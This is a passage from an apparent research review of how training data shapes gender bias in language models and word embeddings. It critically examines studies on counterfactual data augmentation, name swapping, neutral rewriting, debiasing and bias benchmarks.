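The model scores 40% on men in jobs done mostly by women, so it is more likely than not to give a sentence about a male receptionist or nurse a female reading. Klein and colleagues describe the model as defaulting to a male reading, but that default alone would put its score for men close to 100% in every job.

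A combination of job stereotypes and a general lean toward male readings fits better. Male readings outnumber female ones by about 11.5 to 1 for jobs done mostly by men, and female readings outnumber male ones by 1.5 to 1 for jobs done mostly by women. These ratios would result if each job's stereotype multiplied the odds of the matching gender by roughly 4.1 and the general lean multiplied the odds of a male reading by roughly 2.8, since 4.1 × 2.8 is about 11.5 and 4.1 ÷ 2.8 is about 1.5. The stereotype effect is therefore larger, but the male lean is also substantial. These odds are ratios of the number of sentences on either side of a boundary, not probabilities that the model assigned.

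The general lean is the part that might come from representation imbalance, because it affects all jobs alike, as the imbalance does in the constructed corpus. But it has at least three other possible sources:

- Dutch uses historically male nouns for everyone, so the unmarked form may occur mostly with men even in a job done mostly by women.
- The labels may not fit the books. Women are now 75% of Dutch accountants and 80% of sociologists, but the SoNaR corpus dates from 2013 or earlier. If the books describe accountants as men, the model learned an association from the text correctly and the test counted it as a mistake.
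- The boundary may be in the wrong place for job nouns. The classifier learned it mainly from family words and titles. It also includes a constant that shifts the boundary, and the formula for scoring the job nouns leaves that constant out. Unless the constant is close to zero, every job noun's score is off by the same amount.

Telling these apart would require a second model, trained in the same way on books with equal numbers of men and women. If the general lean shrank, the imbalance would be a likely cause. If reweighting affects models as it affects counts, the gap between jobs would remain. Klein and colleagues did not train such a model, but other researchers have compared BERT-style models trained from scratch on original and balanced text.

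### What the job word can reveal

The test is also narrower than the phrase "ignores explicit gender cues" in the paper's full title suggests, because it measures only the numbers for the job noun. BERT could keep the subject's gender in the numbers for "vrouw" ("woman") and use them to predict a hidden pronoun later on. A model that gives "plumber" a male score in "The woman is a plumber" might still predict "she" in the next sentence. Hiding that pronoun and checking the model's prediction would test this directly. Klein and colleagues accordingly limit their conclusions to the model's internal representations.

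The test also ignores how far a word is from the boundary between the male and female sides. A female subject may have moved "plumber" towards the female side, but the sentence would still count as wrong if the word didn't cross the boundary. The average change in score between "The man is a plumber" and "The woman is a plumber" would show whether the subject had any effect.

The number of sentences makes the results look more certain than they are. The 5,148 sentences combine the same few dozen jobs with many subjects, so they are far from independent, and they all come from one trained model. A gap as large as 60% against 9% is unlikely to be an accident, but small differences, such as 9% against 7%, mean little.

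### Masculine generics

The Dutch job nouns are masculine generics, so their gender associations in text can differ from those in the labour market. Suppose some books mention 100 nurses, 80 of them women. If the books call 70 of the women "verpleegster" and the other 10 "verpleger", then "verpleger" refers to 10 women and 20 men. Two-thirds of the people it refers to are men, although most of the nurses are women. In English, "nurse" would refer to all 100.

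How often writers use the female form of a job title depends on the job and the region. Klein and colleagues, drawing on earlier linguistic work, explain that speakers tend to avoid female forms for high-prestige jobs such as lawyer, and that some older forms, such as "directrice" (female director), can sound belittling. Female forms are more common and more accepted in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, than in the Netherlands. A model could therefore learn different associations for the same unmarked noun from two Dutch corpora with the same numbers of men and women.

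Swapping gendered words is also harder in Dutch. If a program adds a swapped copy of the nurse sentences and changes only words such as "she" and "woman", "verpleger" occurs with 30 women and 30 men. But the copy also contains 70 men called "verpleegster", a combination that Klein and colleagues left out of their test as ungrammatical. If the program swaps the job forms too, every female "verpleegster" becomes a male "verpleger" in the copy. This removes the representation imbalance, since the combined text has 100 women and 100 men, but "verpleger" now occurs with 10 women and 90 men, a larger share of men than before.

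People, too, often take masculine job nouns that are meant for everyone to refer mainly to men, as Roos and De Mulder (2025) note in *From “acteurs/actrices” to “zangers/zangeressen”*. The evidence is weaker for the Dutch pronoun "zijn" ("his") in sentences like "Everyone was putting on his shoes". An eye-tracking study, *The processing of the Dutch masculine generic zijn ‘his’ across stereotype contexts* (2018), found no male bias. Redl, Frank and colleagues (2021) repeated the test with 120 people in *The male bias of a generically-intended masculine pronoun* and found a bias only among men, and only in sentences without a stereotype. A second experiment, in which 80 people judged the sentences, found none. A male reading of "verpleger" may therefore reflect how Dutch speakers use and understand job nouns, as well as how often the books mention men.

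### When the associations form

Klein and colleagues modelled their method on that of van der Wal, Jumelet and colleagues (2022), in *The Birth of Bias*, who trained the English LSTM described earlier. They trained it three times from different random starting points and divided its development into three phases:

- In the formation phase, roughly the first 30% of the first epoch, the number that best separates male from female words keeps changing.
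- In the consolidation phase, the model settles on one number and gradually rearranges its embeddings around it. By the end of the first epoch, a classifier that uses the whole embedding is about 85% accurate.
- In the specialisation phase, after about three epochs, accuracy levels off at about 93% while more of the gender information gathers in that one number.

The Dutch model took about 20 epochs to reach a similar accuracy, but epochs are a poor way to compare it with the LSTM because one epoch was about 90 million words for the LSTM and about 21 million for the Dutch model. BERT models also usually learn only from the roughly 15% of words hidden in each pass, while an LSTM learns from every word.

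Van der Wal and colleagues also compared the text itself with US labour statistics. They used PMI to measure how strongly each job word co-occurred with female words and with male words. A job's male share had a correlation of −0.23 with its female-word PMI, 0.12 with its male-word PMI, and 0.33 with the difference between the two PMI scores. Female words near a job are thus more informative about its male share than male words are, which makes sense if writers use male words more loosely.

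The LSTM's scores for the jobs matched the labour statistics better than any of these measures, with a correlation of about 0.5. (The 2022 paper gives about 0.4, but it uses Pearson correlations, while the thesis uses Spearman correlations, which compare only rankings.) One explanation is that the model generalises between jobs. "Receptionist" is rare in the text, but if it appears in similar contexts to other office jobs, it may take on their gender associations. In that case, balancing the pronouns near one job word would not fully remove its gender association.

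Another explanation is that PMI is unreliable for rare words. In the full copy of Wikipedia that Valentini and colleagues used, PMI matched women's share of jobs much more closely. The LSTM may average out noise in the raw counts. Both explanations fit the results, because the researchers compared the Dutch model with its text but never changed the text.

The researchers changed the model by repeatedly finding the gender direction in the LSTM's embeddings and removing it. After one removal, job words leaned much less towards female, but the average male lean increased. Three removals reduced both leans, with little loss in the model's ability to predict words. In a separate test that compared whole sentences, however, the first removal mainly reduced the male bias, and the researchers had no satisfying explanation. A correction that treats the two genders alike can therefore affect them differently,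 and which one it affects more can depend on the measure.

The thesis extends part of this work to two transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. Van der Wal used BERT models trained from several random starting points and a Pythia model with 70 million parameters. Neither had a single dominant number for gender. A classifier needed up to 10% of the numbers in each embedding to reach high accuracy, which fits the Dutch finding that no single number is essential. The comparison is loose because the thesis examined the input embeddings, while Klein and colleagues examined the last layer.

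The transformers also developed differently from each other. Van der Wal compared each job's gender score in the embeddings with its score in whole sentences. The correlation between the two scores fell from 0.55 early in training to 0.34 at the end in BERT, but rose from 0.27 to 0.57 in Pythia. Van der Wal did not test how the transformers' associations relate to word counts, because the models' training corpora are very large and only partly accessible. The evidence that frequency matters first and co-occurrence later therefore comes only from the LSTM.

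### Training on one decade at a time

*When More Data Is Not Enough* (2026) varied the training text by period. It continued pretraining an English BERT model on text from single decades between the 1910s and the 2010s, then compared the resulting models' gender associations with a survey of gender attitudes and with the proportions of men and women in various occupations.

In a similar study, *Comparing Gender Bias in Lexical Semantics and World Knowledge*, Ge, Gu and colleagues (2024) continued the training of BERT and three other models on 30.6 million words of American English from the 1990s. They scored each adjective or job by whether its embedding was closer to the average of the female words or of the male words. They measured how much of the variation in people's ratings of the adjectives, or in census figures for the jobs, these scores explained. Before the extra training, all four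 models did worse on the adjectives than Word2Vec trained on the 1990s text, which explained about 10% of the variation. BERT improved the most from the extra training.

Like WEAT, this measure is unaffected by a lean that all the words share, so it largely misses representation imbalance. A model that closely matches the census orders the jobs correctly, but it could still lean male on all of them.

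*When More Data Is Not Enough* found that models trained on a growing collection of text, from the 1950s up to the 2010s, did not match the 1950s survey steadily better as the collection grew. This is a weak test of whether quantity matters, since there is little reason to expect text from the 2000s to improve a match with attitudes from the 1950s. The paper also found that the best match did not always come from the survey's own decade. This is more informative, and suggests that choosing text from a particular period is an unreliable way to give a model that period's attitudes.

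The results for occupations were more stable. The quality of the match rose and fell across the models in almost the same way whether the occupational data came from the 1950s, the 1970s or the 1990s. The choice of decade mainly changed the overall level of the match. The study concludes that language preserves a pattern of men's and women's work even as the workforce changes.

There are two simpler explanations. Nursing was mostly female and plumbing mostly male in all three periods, so the three datasets probably rank jobs similarly, and any model would then match them in similar ways. All the models also started from the same BERT, which had already learned associations from modern text, and training on one decade may not have erased them. Training a model from scratch on each decade, as Klein and colleagues did with their Dutch books, would rule out the second explanation.

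Even then, comparing decades could not isolate the effect of the imbalance, because both the imbalance and the gender associations in English text change over time, as they did in library fiction.

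## Word embeddings retrained after text was deleted, swapped or neutralised

Researchers can avoid the problem with comparing decades by editing a single corpus and training the same kind of model on the original and edited versions. Most of the early experiments of this kind, in 2018 and 2019, used word embeddings, which can be retrained many times with little compute. Researchers deleted articles, swapped gendered words and, in later experiments, replaced gendered words with neutral ones. These experiments raised questions about measurement that also apply to larger models.

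### Deleting the most influential articles

Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, looked for the articles that contribute most to a bias score. They used WEAT to measure how much more science words such as "physics" and "astronomy" lean towards male words than arts words such as "poetry" and "dance" do. An article's contribution is the score with the article in the corpus minus the score without it. Their larger corpus had 1.4 million *New York Times* articles, too many to retrain an embedding without each one in turn, so they estimated the contributions.

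Their embedding method, GloVe, starts from a table of how often each word occurs near each other word, and fits the vectors to the logarithms of these counts. The estimate has four steps:

1. Train an embedding on the whole corpus and compute the bias score.
2. Subtract one article's counts from the table.
3. For each test word in the article, estimate how its vector would move if everything else in the model stayed fixed.
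4. Compute the score again with the moved vectors.

Step 3 uses an approximation from statistics called an influence function:

new vector ≈ old vector − H⁻¹g

Here, g is the change in the slope of the training penalty when the article's counts are removed, and H describes how strongly the rest of the corpus constrains the vector. Removing one article barely moves the vector of a common word, because many other counts constrain it, but can move the vector of a rare word a long way.

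To check the estimates, Brunet and colleagues deleted sets of articles and trained new embeddings. The estimated and actual scores matched closely, with an r² of at least 0.985 in every setup. Of the 40 sets they chose for their estimated influence, 38 changed the score significantly, compared with only 2 of 36 random sets. In a corpus of 29,344 articles from Simple English Wikipedia, they also compared their method with a simpler one that chose articles by PMI:

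| Articles deleted | Change in score, chosen by influence | Change in score, chosen by PMI |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −40% | −4% |
| 30 | −57% | −23% |
| 100 | −147% | −50% |
| 300 | −187% | −67% |

A fall of more than 100% means the score reversed, so that arts words leaned more male than science words. Deleting about 0.07% of the articles in the *New York Times* corpus was enough to reverse it. The articles were chosen using estimates made for GloVe, but deleting 10,000 of them, less than 1% of the corpus, also lowered the Word2Vec score from 1.35 to 0.11.

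The score reversed even though deleting 0.07% of the newspaper's articles can hardly have changed its ratio of male to female mentions.

Most of the influential articles affected the score in understandable ways. Obituaries of male astronomers raised it, while an article about the obstacles facing women in astronomy lowered it. But many of these articles were influential because they contained "astronomy" or "hers", the rarest words in their respective lists, and the embeddings of rare words change most easily. Brunet and colleagues point out that this makes WEAT easy to manipulate. They also used the same word lists to choose the articles and to judge the result. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that a few articles can control a WEAT score, and weaker evidence that deleting them removes the association between men and science in general.

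### Adding a swapped copy

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*, introduced CDA as a general method for any training data:

1. Copy every training example.
2. In the copy, replace each gendered word with its partner from a list of pairs, such as "king" and "queen".
3. If the example has a correct answer, keep it the same.
4. Train on the original and the copy together.

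They tested CDA on complete language systems, not just embeddings. One was an LSTM language model trained on a small set of Wikipedia articles. For each of many jobs, they measured how much the job's log-probability differed between "He is a" and "She is a", then averaged the absolute differences. Because the pronoun is given in each case, the score measures gender association, not how often each pronoun occurs.

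The average difference was 0.054 before CDA, meaning a typical job was about 5.5% more likely after one pronoun than after the other. CDA reduced the difference to 0.008 and made the model only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. The relative reduction is large, but the bias was small to begin with. A large reduction is also expected because the test swaps the same pronouns as the training data.

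The other systems were coreference models, which work out whether words such as "doctor" and "he" refer to the same person. In one, CDA reduced the average gap between the scores for male and female pronouns from 3.00 to 1.03, with no loss of accuracy.

Lu and colleagues also designed a more careful version, the grammar intervention. It uses parts of speech to choose the right pronoun and leaves gendered words unchanged when they refer to a named person, because swapping them could turn Queen Elizabeth into King Elizabeth. In the language model, it reduced the difference only to 0.029.

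The rule about names probably explains much of this weaker effect. Suppose that "executive" occurs with 80 male and 20 female mentions, and that half of each refer to someone named in the text. The swapped copy keeps the 40 named men and 10 named women but turns the other 40 men into women and the other 10 women into men, which gives 50 male and 50 female mentions. Together, the original and the copy have 130 male and 70 female mentions, or 65% male, whereas swapping everyone would have made it 50%.

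### Swapping first names

Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019), in *It's All in the Name*, warn that the rule about names could even strengthen a stereotype, because it repeats a sentence about a successful male executive without changing it. Repetition alone does not change the proportions in a count table, and the male share of mentions of "executive" would rise only if most of the unnamed executives were women. But their basic concern is right, because the rule leaves many associations unchanged.

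Their solution, the Names Intervention, swaps first names too. They took the 2,500 most common male names and the 2,500 most common female names from US Social Security records and paired those that were similar both in frequency and in how strongly they indicate gender. Frequency matters because if "James" became the much rarer "Sybil", most occurrences of "Sybil" would come from sentences originally about men, and the name would become a new marker of male contexts. The strength of the gender association matters because if "John" were paired with "Taylor", which men and women both use, some men called Taylor would become men called John.

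Hall Maudslay and colleagues also introduced CDS, which swaps the gendered words in each document with probability one half, instead of adding a swapped copy as CDA does. They were concerned that CDA gives a corpus unnatural statistics, since almost every word occurs an even number of times and no word occurs just once. Swapping whole documents keeps each person's gender consistent throughout a text.

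They trained Word2Vec on Wikipedia and on Gigaword, a large collection of news articles. The table gives WEAT effect sizes, where a positive score means that maths or science words lean more male than arts words:

| Training text | Gigaword, maths | Gigaword, science | Wikipedia, maths | Wikipedia, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.32 | 1.50 | 1.64 | 1.51 |
| CDA | 0.67 | 1.05 | 1.58 | 1.66 |
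| CDA with grammar rules | 1.16 | 1.46 | 1.52 | 1.57 |
| CDS with names | −0.19 | 0.48 | 1.05 | 1.37 |

Swapping names made the largest difference in both corpora. Another test compared how close male and female first names were to career words and family words. Plain CDA, which ignores names, left this score essentially unchanged, as expected (1.79 instead of 1.74 on Gigaword). CDS with names lowered it to 1.45.

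The small effect of plain CDA on Wikipedia is surprising, because nearly every context of "he" also occurs with "she" in the enlarged corpus. Part of the reason may be that the effect size is a difference divided by a standard deviation. If every word's leaning shrank to a tenth, the difference and the standard deviation would shrink equally and the effect size would not change, so a large effect size can describe a consistent but tiny difference.

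Dev and Phillips (2019), in *Attenuating Bias in Word Vectors*, used a list of 75 gendered word pairs to randomly swap words in Wikipedia for their opposite-gender counterparts, then retrained GloVe. They ranked occupations by closeness to male words and again by closeness to female words, then correlated the two rankings, with 1 meaning they were identical. Swapping each word with a probability of one half raised the correlation from 0.80 to 0.98. When they ranked occupations by closeness to male and female first names instead, the correlation fell from 0.83 to 0.71. They had not swapped the names, which explains why this correlation did not rise, but not why it fell.

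### Problems with swapping whole novels

Researchers rarely read the millions of sentences that a program swaps. Draelos (2026), in *Matriarchy Classics*, examined the results much more closely, using software to swap gender throughout *Pride and Prejudice* and *The Great Gatsby*. The swapped novels are meant for readers, not for training models, but they show what can go wrong in a training corpus:

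- "Her" can become "him" or "his", and "his" can become "her" or "hers". Draelos's software asks a language model to choose between the two. It still made a mistake in the sentence where Daisy takes a man's arm. The swapped version reads "David put his arm through her abruptly", with "her" instead of "hers".
- Some titles are also ordinary words. The software changes "Miss" to "Mister" and "Count" to "Countess" only when they have a capital letter, so that "I miss you" stays the same. A sentence that begins "Count the apples" would still go wrong.
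- Leaving names unchanged makes the story hard to follow. Draelos chose new names by hand, usually ones that sounded similar, such as David for Daisy. *The Great Gatsby* has more than eighty named characters.
- Pregnancy has no male equivalent. Draelos left it in place, which produced the sentence "The next April David had his little boy".

Draelos also asked ChatGPT to do the swapping. In one passage, it changed the gender of a dog but not that of a Finnish woman who cooks breakfast. Draelos attributes this to gender bias, but one example isn't enough to rule out an ordinary mistake.

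The errors are probably too rare to matter much in training. Draelos corrected about 42 of the 3,407 sentences in *The Great Gatsby*, or 1.2%. The figure for *Pride and Prejudice* was 0.2%, but Draelos checked only excerpts of that book, so some errors may remain.

The choice of words to swap matters more, because it determines which associations remain. Draelos's software swaps "handsome" with "beautiful" and changes "gown" to "coat", which makes sense in a novel. In CDA, the same rules would preserve a stereotype, because a sentence about a beautiful woman would produce a copy about a handsome man, and "beautiful" would still occur mainly with women. If "beautiful" were not swapped, the copy would be about a beautiful man and the association would disappear.

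The list that Lu and colleagues used has the same problem with some job titles. It pairs "manager" with "manageress", so a male manager becomes a female manageress in the copy, and the word "manager" remains as strongly associated with men as before. Hall Maudslay and colleagues criticise this pair because "manager" has become a gender-neutral word. The list also pairs "governor" with "matron" and "sire" with "dam", so a simple program would replace "dam" with "sire" even when it means a barrier across a river. *De-amplifying Bias from Differential Privacy in Language Model Fine-tuning* (2024) used many of the same pairs six years later, including "manager" and "manageress".

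The link between pregnancy and women is a fact, not a stereotype, but CDA still adds a mention of a pregnant man for every mention of a pregnant woman in the original text. To preserve such facts, someone has to decide which sentences not to swap.

Swapping is harder still in languages where adjectives, articles and other words change with gender, because a program has to find and change every word that agrees with the person. *Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem* (2020) works around this by swapping the gendered words on the English side of a translated text and having a translation system produce the other language again.

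### Rewriting with neutral words

Neutral rewriting avoids some of these problems because it does not need an opposite for every word. The usual tool for English is *NeuTral Rewriter* (Vanmassenhove, Emmery and Shterionov, 2021), which changes "he" and "she" to "they" and adjusts the verb, so that "she works" becomes "they work". It can also replace nouns such as "chairwoman" with "chairperson". "Her" is still ambiguous, since it can become "them" or "their". On 500 sentences from Reddit, the version based on hand-written rules got about 0.5% of words wrong. One typical mistake was changing "he's worked" to "they are worked", because "'s" was treated as "is" instead of "has".

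Bartl and Leavy's *From Inclusive Language to Inclusive AI* (2024) used this program to rewrite about 250 million tokens of web pages, news and Wikipedia. The program also replaced 91 gendered nouns but left names alone. In one sentence, a fireman named Zachary kept his name but became a firefighter referred to as "they". Bartl and Leavy then trained one Word2Vec model on the original text and another on the rewritten text.

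Bartl and Leavy report both the effect size and the plain WEAT score, which is not divided by a standard deviation. They also ran tests that have nothing to do with gender, such as whether flowers are closer than insects to pleasant words:

| Test | Plain score, before → after | Change | Effect size, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender: career and family | 1.28 → 1.06 | −17% | 1.95 → 1.92 |
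| Gender: maths and arts | 0.26 → 0.23 | −12% | 1.37 → 1.51 |
| Gender: science and arts | 0.20 → 0.19 | −5% | 0.86 → 1.04 |
| Gender: male and female professions | 0.97 → 0.76 | −22% | 1.49 → 1.48 |
| Gender: computer science and childcare | 0.81 → 0.69 | −15% | 1.87 → 1.18 |
| No gender: flowers and insects | 1.95 → 1.82 | −7% | 1.51 → 1.44 |
| No gender: instruments and weapons | 2.97 → 2.81 | −5% | 1.62 → 1.62 |

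Bartl and Leavy conclude from the fall in all five gender scores that neutral rewriting reduces stereotyping. The evidence is strongest for professions and for career and family. The fall for science and arts is no larger than the falls in the two tests without gender, so it may be unrelated to the gendered words. Chance may also have affected the scores, because each comes from a single model. When Brunet and colleagues retrained GloVe on unchanged text, the effect size for science and arts had a standard deviation of 0.12 to 0.15.

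The effect sizes changed differently from the plain scores, and two of the five rose. Bartl and Leavy's results for another method, hard debiasing, confirm that effect sizes can be misleading here. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016) introduced this method, which leaves the text unchanged and removes the gender direction from the finished embeddings of neutral words. It reduced the plain score for maths and arts to about zero, but the effect size was still 1.42.

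A list of 91 nouns covers only a small part of gendered vocabulary. For *From Showgirls to Performers*, Bartl and Leavy (2024) compiled 692 pairs of gendered terms and neutral alternatives by searching for words with parts such as "-man" and "-girl". In 200 million tokens of web text, "spokesman" occurred 44,004 times and "spokeswoman" 14,044 times, while "businessman" outnumbered "businesswoman" by almost 17 to 1. Replacing such words with neutral ones removes their contribution to the imbalance in representation. Bartl and Leavy also fine-tuned three language models on neutral text and found less stereotyping overall.

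### Gender without gendered words

Even a complete list would leave many clues to a person's gender. In *Bias Aware AI*, a 2026 report from the University at Buffalo, Saran and George removed gender from Wikipedia biographies and *New York Times* obituaries in steps, neutralising titles, then pronouns, and finally names and gendered nouns. After each step, they measured how well different models could still tell whether the text was about a man or a woman.

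After the last step, a version of BERT trained for this task still classified 96.4% of the obituaries correctly, compared with 96.5% after the first step. Because 82% of the obituaries were about men, always guessing "man" would score only about 82% if the test set had the same proportions. The evidence is weaker for one set of short Wikipedia biographies, where Llama 2 scored 82.8% without any training for the task. Saran and George describe this as well above chance, but 83% of these biographies were about men, so always guessing "man" would do about as well.

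They also found that apparently neutral words can indicate gender. "Air" was one of the strongest signs that an obituary was about a man, mainly because of phrases such as "air force". Military phrases made up 64% of its uses in men's obituaries and 10% in women's. "World" was similar because of the two world wars. Deleting these phrases would make gender harder to guess but would also remove important facts about people's lives.

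This loss of information could make a model worse at other tasks, such as identifying someone's occupation. Saran and George discuss this risk but did not fully measure it. The embedding experiments suggest that milder changes to the text do little harm. When Hall Maudslay and colleagues compared their Wikipedia embeddings with people's ratings of word similarity, the correlation fell only from 0.368 to 0.362 after CDS with names. Neutral rewriting changed Bartl and Leavy's results by at most 0.01. Dev and Phillips found a larger drop on one similarity test, from 0.637 to 0.567, perhaps because they flipped words one at a time and often mixed genders within a sentence.

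### Words that still cluster by gender

The clues that remain in text can also remain in embeddings. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) tested two methods that had greatly reduced measured gender bias without changing the text. One was hard debiasing. The other, GN-GloVe, changes the training procedure so that most information about gender goes into one number in each embedding, which a user can then discard.

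Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 words that leaned most male in the original embedding and the 500 that leaned most female, leaving out words such as "mother" that are gendered by definition. They then used a program to sort all 1,000 words into two clusters by similarity, without gender labels. After hard debiasing, the clusters still matched the original gender leanings of 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before. For GN-GloVe, the figure was 85.6%.

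They also trained a classifier on 1,000 words that had leaned strongly male or female and tested it on 4,000 others. It classified 89% correctly after hard debiasing and 97% with GN-GloVe, compared with about 98% for the original embeddings.

This is because both methods mainly change how neutral words relate to gendered ones. After debiasing, "nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Gonen and Goldberg warn that a program that screens job applications could use such similarities to favour men without relying on any explicitly gendered word.

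Swapping has the same weakness. It changes the pronouns near "nurse" but not the other words that appear near both "nurse" and "receptionist". Hall Maudslay and colleagues found that CDA without names failed the clustering test, as did CDA and CDS with the grammar rules. Swapping names as well did significantly better. On a scale from 0 to 1, CDS with names lowered the match between clusters and gender from about 1 to 0.42 on Gigaword and to 0.61 on Wikipedia.

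These reductions of 58% and 39% sound larger than they are, because the scale is not a percentage of words. If the errors are spread evenly over two clusters of equal size, a score of 0.61 means that about 92% of words are still in the cluster for their original gender, and 0.42 means about 86%. Similarly, the classifier test still classified 88.9% of words correctly on Wikipedia. Gonen and Goldberg called hard debiasing superficial after finding almost exactly the same result, although the two studies used different corpora.

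| Method | Clustering test | Classifier accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Hard debiasing | Fails: 92.5% still match | 88.9% |
| GN-GloVe | Fails: 85.6% still match | 96.5% |
| CDA without names | Fails | High |
| CDS with names, Wikipedia | Passes in part: roughly 92% still match | 88.9% |
| Neutral rewriting | Little change: 66% before, 64% after | 96% |

Neutral rewriting had little effect on either test. Classifier accuracy fell only from 98% to 96%. The clustering result is hard to interpret because the clusters in Bartl and Leavy's original model matched gender only 66% of the time, not far above the 50% expected by chance. Brunet and colleagues first released their deletion experiments before this test existed and report no results for it.

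Passing the test completely may not be a sensible goal. Hall Maudslay and colleagues point out that "engineer" and "car" can be related for reasons that have nothing to do with gender, even if both lean male. The test's male and female words also tend to come from different subjects. In Gonen and Goldberg's data, the most female words included "bra" and "breastfeeding", and the most male "rookie" and "training camp". A program could separate these words by distinguishing sport from clothing and childcare, even if the corpus never mentioned anyone's gender. Comparing words from the same subject, such as "nurse" and "surgeon", would better show whether gender itself still separates them.

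## BERT-style models trained from the start on balanced text

Training a language model from scratch on several versions of a corpus takes far more compute than retraining a word embedding. BERT takes more than 500 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) to train, so most researchers have tried to correct finished models instead. Trhlik and colleagues used a smaller BERT-style model that trains in about 30 GPU-hours, so they could train it repeatedly on edited versions of the same text.

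### The BabyLM experiments

Trhlik and colleagues used LTG-Baseline, a version of a strong BabyLM Challenge entry that needs less compute. It is trained for 20 passes over the competition's 100-million-word corpus, or about 140,000 steps. To balance the corpus, they applied counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) to every sentence with a gendered word, which enlarged the corpus by about 59%.

They tracked two averages during training. Composite bias is the mean of the CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet scores, and composite performance is the mean of three tests of grammar and basic world knowledge. They needed both because better models tend to score as more biased. The two averages had a correlation of 0.83 across 9 BabyLM models and 0.75 across 16 standard models. Anything that makes a model worse at language could therefore lower its bias score.

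The model trained on the original corpus picked up bias early and learned language more gradually. The model trained on the CDA corpus learned some aspects of language more slowly but came close to the original model's performance by the end, with clearly less bias.

Trhlik and colleagues also tested whether the size of the corpus explained this result. Every model trained for the same number of steps, so the model with the larger corpus went through it only about 12.6 times instead of 20. They trained another model on the original corpus plus randomly repeated sentences, as many as CDA had added. Its performance dropped as much as with CDA, but its bias fell only slightly. Most of CDA's reduction in bias therefore came from the swapped words, not from repetition or slower learning.

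Trhlik and colleagues also repeated the CDA training with four random seeds and got similar curves each time. They don't describe doing the same for the original corpus or the control, so the control's small fall in bias could be chance.

Apart from the difference in balance, the CDA corpus also has a larger share of sentences with gendered words than the control. If swapping added 59% to the corpus, these sentences made up about 59% of both the original and the control, but about 74% of the CDA corpus (118 parts out of 159). A control that repeated the gendered sentences unchanged would be a closer comparison. It probably wouldn't overturn the result, since there is no obvious reason why more gendered text would make a model less biased.

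### What the bias score includes

CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet also contain items about race, religion and other groups, and Trhlik and colleagues do not report a separate gender score for these models. CDA changed only gendered words, so the gender items probably account for most of the fall, though the average alone can't show which items changed. If they do, the average understates the effect on gender bias. For example, if one item in five were about gender and only those items changed, a 10-point fall in the gender score would lower the average by 2 points.

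Averaging two benchmarks can also hide changes in opposite directions. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, compared the gender items of CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet on a set of BERT-style models. The two scores had a correlation of only 0.33, which was not statistically significant. The set included two models trained from scratch with CDA, and the table shows their scores on corrected versions of the benchmarks, along with the average of the two:

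| Model | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large, original | 57.6 | 65.0 | 61.3 |
| BERT-large, CDA from scratch | 57.6 | 62.2 | 59.9 |
| ALBERT-large, original | 50.3 | 62.2 | 56.3 |
| ALBERT-large, CDA from scratch | 56.0 | 56.6 | 56.3 |

ALBERT, a more compact variant of BERT, became more biased on one benchmark and less biased on the other, by more than 5 points each, while the average stayed the same. The results differ partly because the benchmarks cover different topics. More than half of the gender items in CrowS-Pairs concern roles and behaviour, compared with 22% in StereoSet, where attitudes and beliefs are the largest group. When Zakizadeh and Pilehvar gave four kinds of stereotype equal weight, the correlation between the corrected benchmarks rose from 0.45 to 0.67.

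The composite score can also fall without gender balancing. Trhlik and colleagues used software that labelled about 3.4% of the sentences in the BabyLM corpus as toxic or hateful. Deleting these sentences reduced bias substantially and made performance slightly worse. Deleting the same number of non-toxic sentences caused a similar loss of performance without a comparable fall in bias.

The deletion probably removed too little text to even out the corpus's male-to-female ratio of 2 to 1. Even if the toxic sentences had twice the usual density of gendered words, and all of those words were male, deleting them would lower the ratio only to about 1.8 to 1. A good part of what the composite score measures therefore seems to come from hostile statements, regardless of how often the text mentions men and women.

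Trhlik and colleagues also used Llama 3.3, a much larger language model, to rewrite the toxic sentences to be harmless. This reduced bias surprisingly little, perhaps because the rewritten sentences introduced Llama's own biases.

### Equal numbers and equal contexts

Trhlik and colleagues conclude that their controls isolated gender imbalance as a cause of bias. The repeated sentences do rule out corpus size, but CDA changes gender associations as well as representation. In the constructed corpus of the first section, it removed every gender association along with the representation imbalance. We therefore can't tell from a model trained on such text which change mattered.

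Equal totals might not lower a stereotype score. One CrowS-Pairs item compares "Women don't know how to drive" with the same sentence about men. A model that gives male words a higher probability everywhere would tend to score the sentence about men higher, which is the unstereotyped version. Removing this tendency could therefore make the model look more biased on items like this one, and less biased on items where the stereotype is about men. The size of the effect depends partly on whether the scoring method counts the probability of the gendered word itself.

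Two more corpora would help to separate the explanations:

- **Equal totals, original associations.** Repeat every sentence whose only gendered words are female. If each gendered sentence mentioned only one gender and a third of them were about women, this would equalise the totals and enlarge the corpus by about 20%. Each word's gender association would stay roughly the same.
- **Original totals, no associations.** Start from the CDA corpus, where every gendered sentence has a male and a female version, and repeat all the male versions. Men would again outnumber women by 2 to 1, but every job would have the same 2-to-1 ratio.

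Only the first corpus should produce a less biased model if the representation imbalance caused the bias, and only the second should if the associations caused it. At about 30 GPU-hours each, the two runs would take far less compute than training one ordinary BERT, but Trhlik and colleagues did not try either.

Speech translation, where a model often has to choose a masculine or feminine form, offers some indirect evidence. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025) compared these choices with the models' training data, which leaned masculine overall. The models reflected this lean, but they did not simply give each term the gender it had most often in the data. An effect of the overall totals, separate from each term's own counts, would produce this pattern, but the study can't confirm such an effect because it did not change the data.

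### CDA and dropout in BERT-Large

Webster, Wang and colleagues at Google ran the first large experiment of this kind. In *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models* (2020), they trained BERT-Large, which has 334 million parameters, from scratch on CDA text for a million steps. They also duplicated the sentences without gendered words, so gendered text kept its original share of the corpus, unlike in the BabyLM experiment.

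They compared CDA with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Dropout usually helps to keep a model from memorising its training data, and they suspected that it might also weaken links between words. They used several measures:

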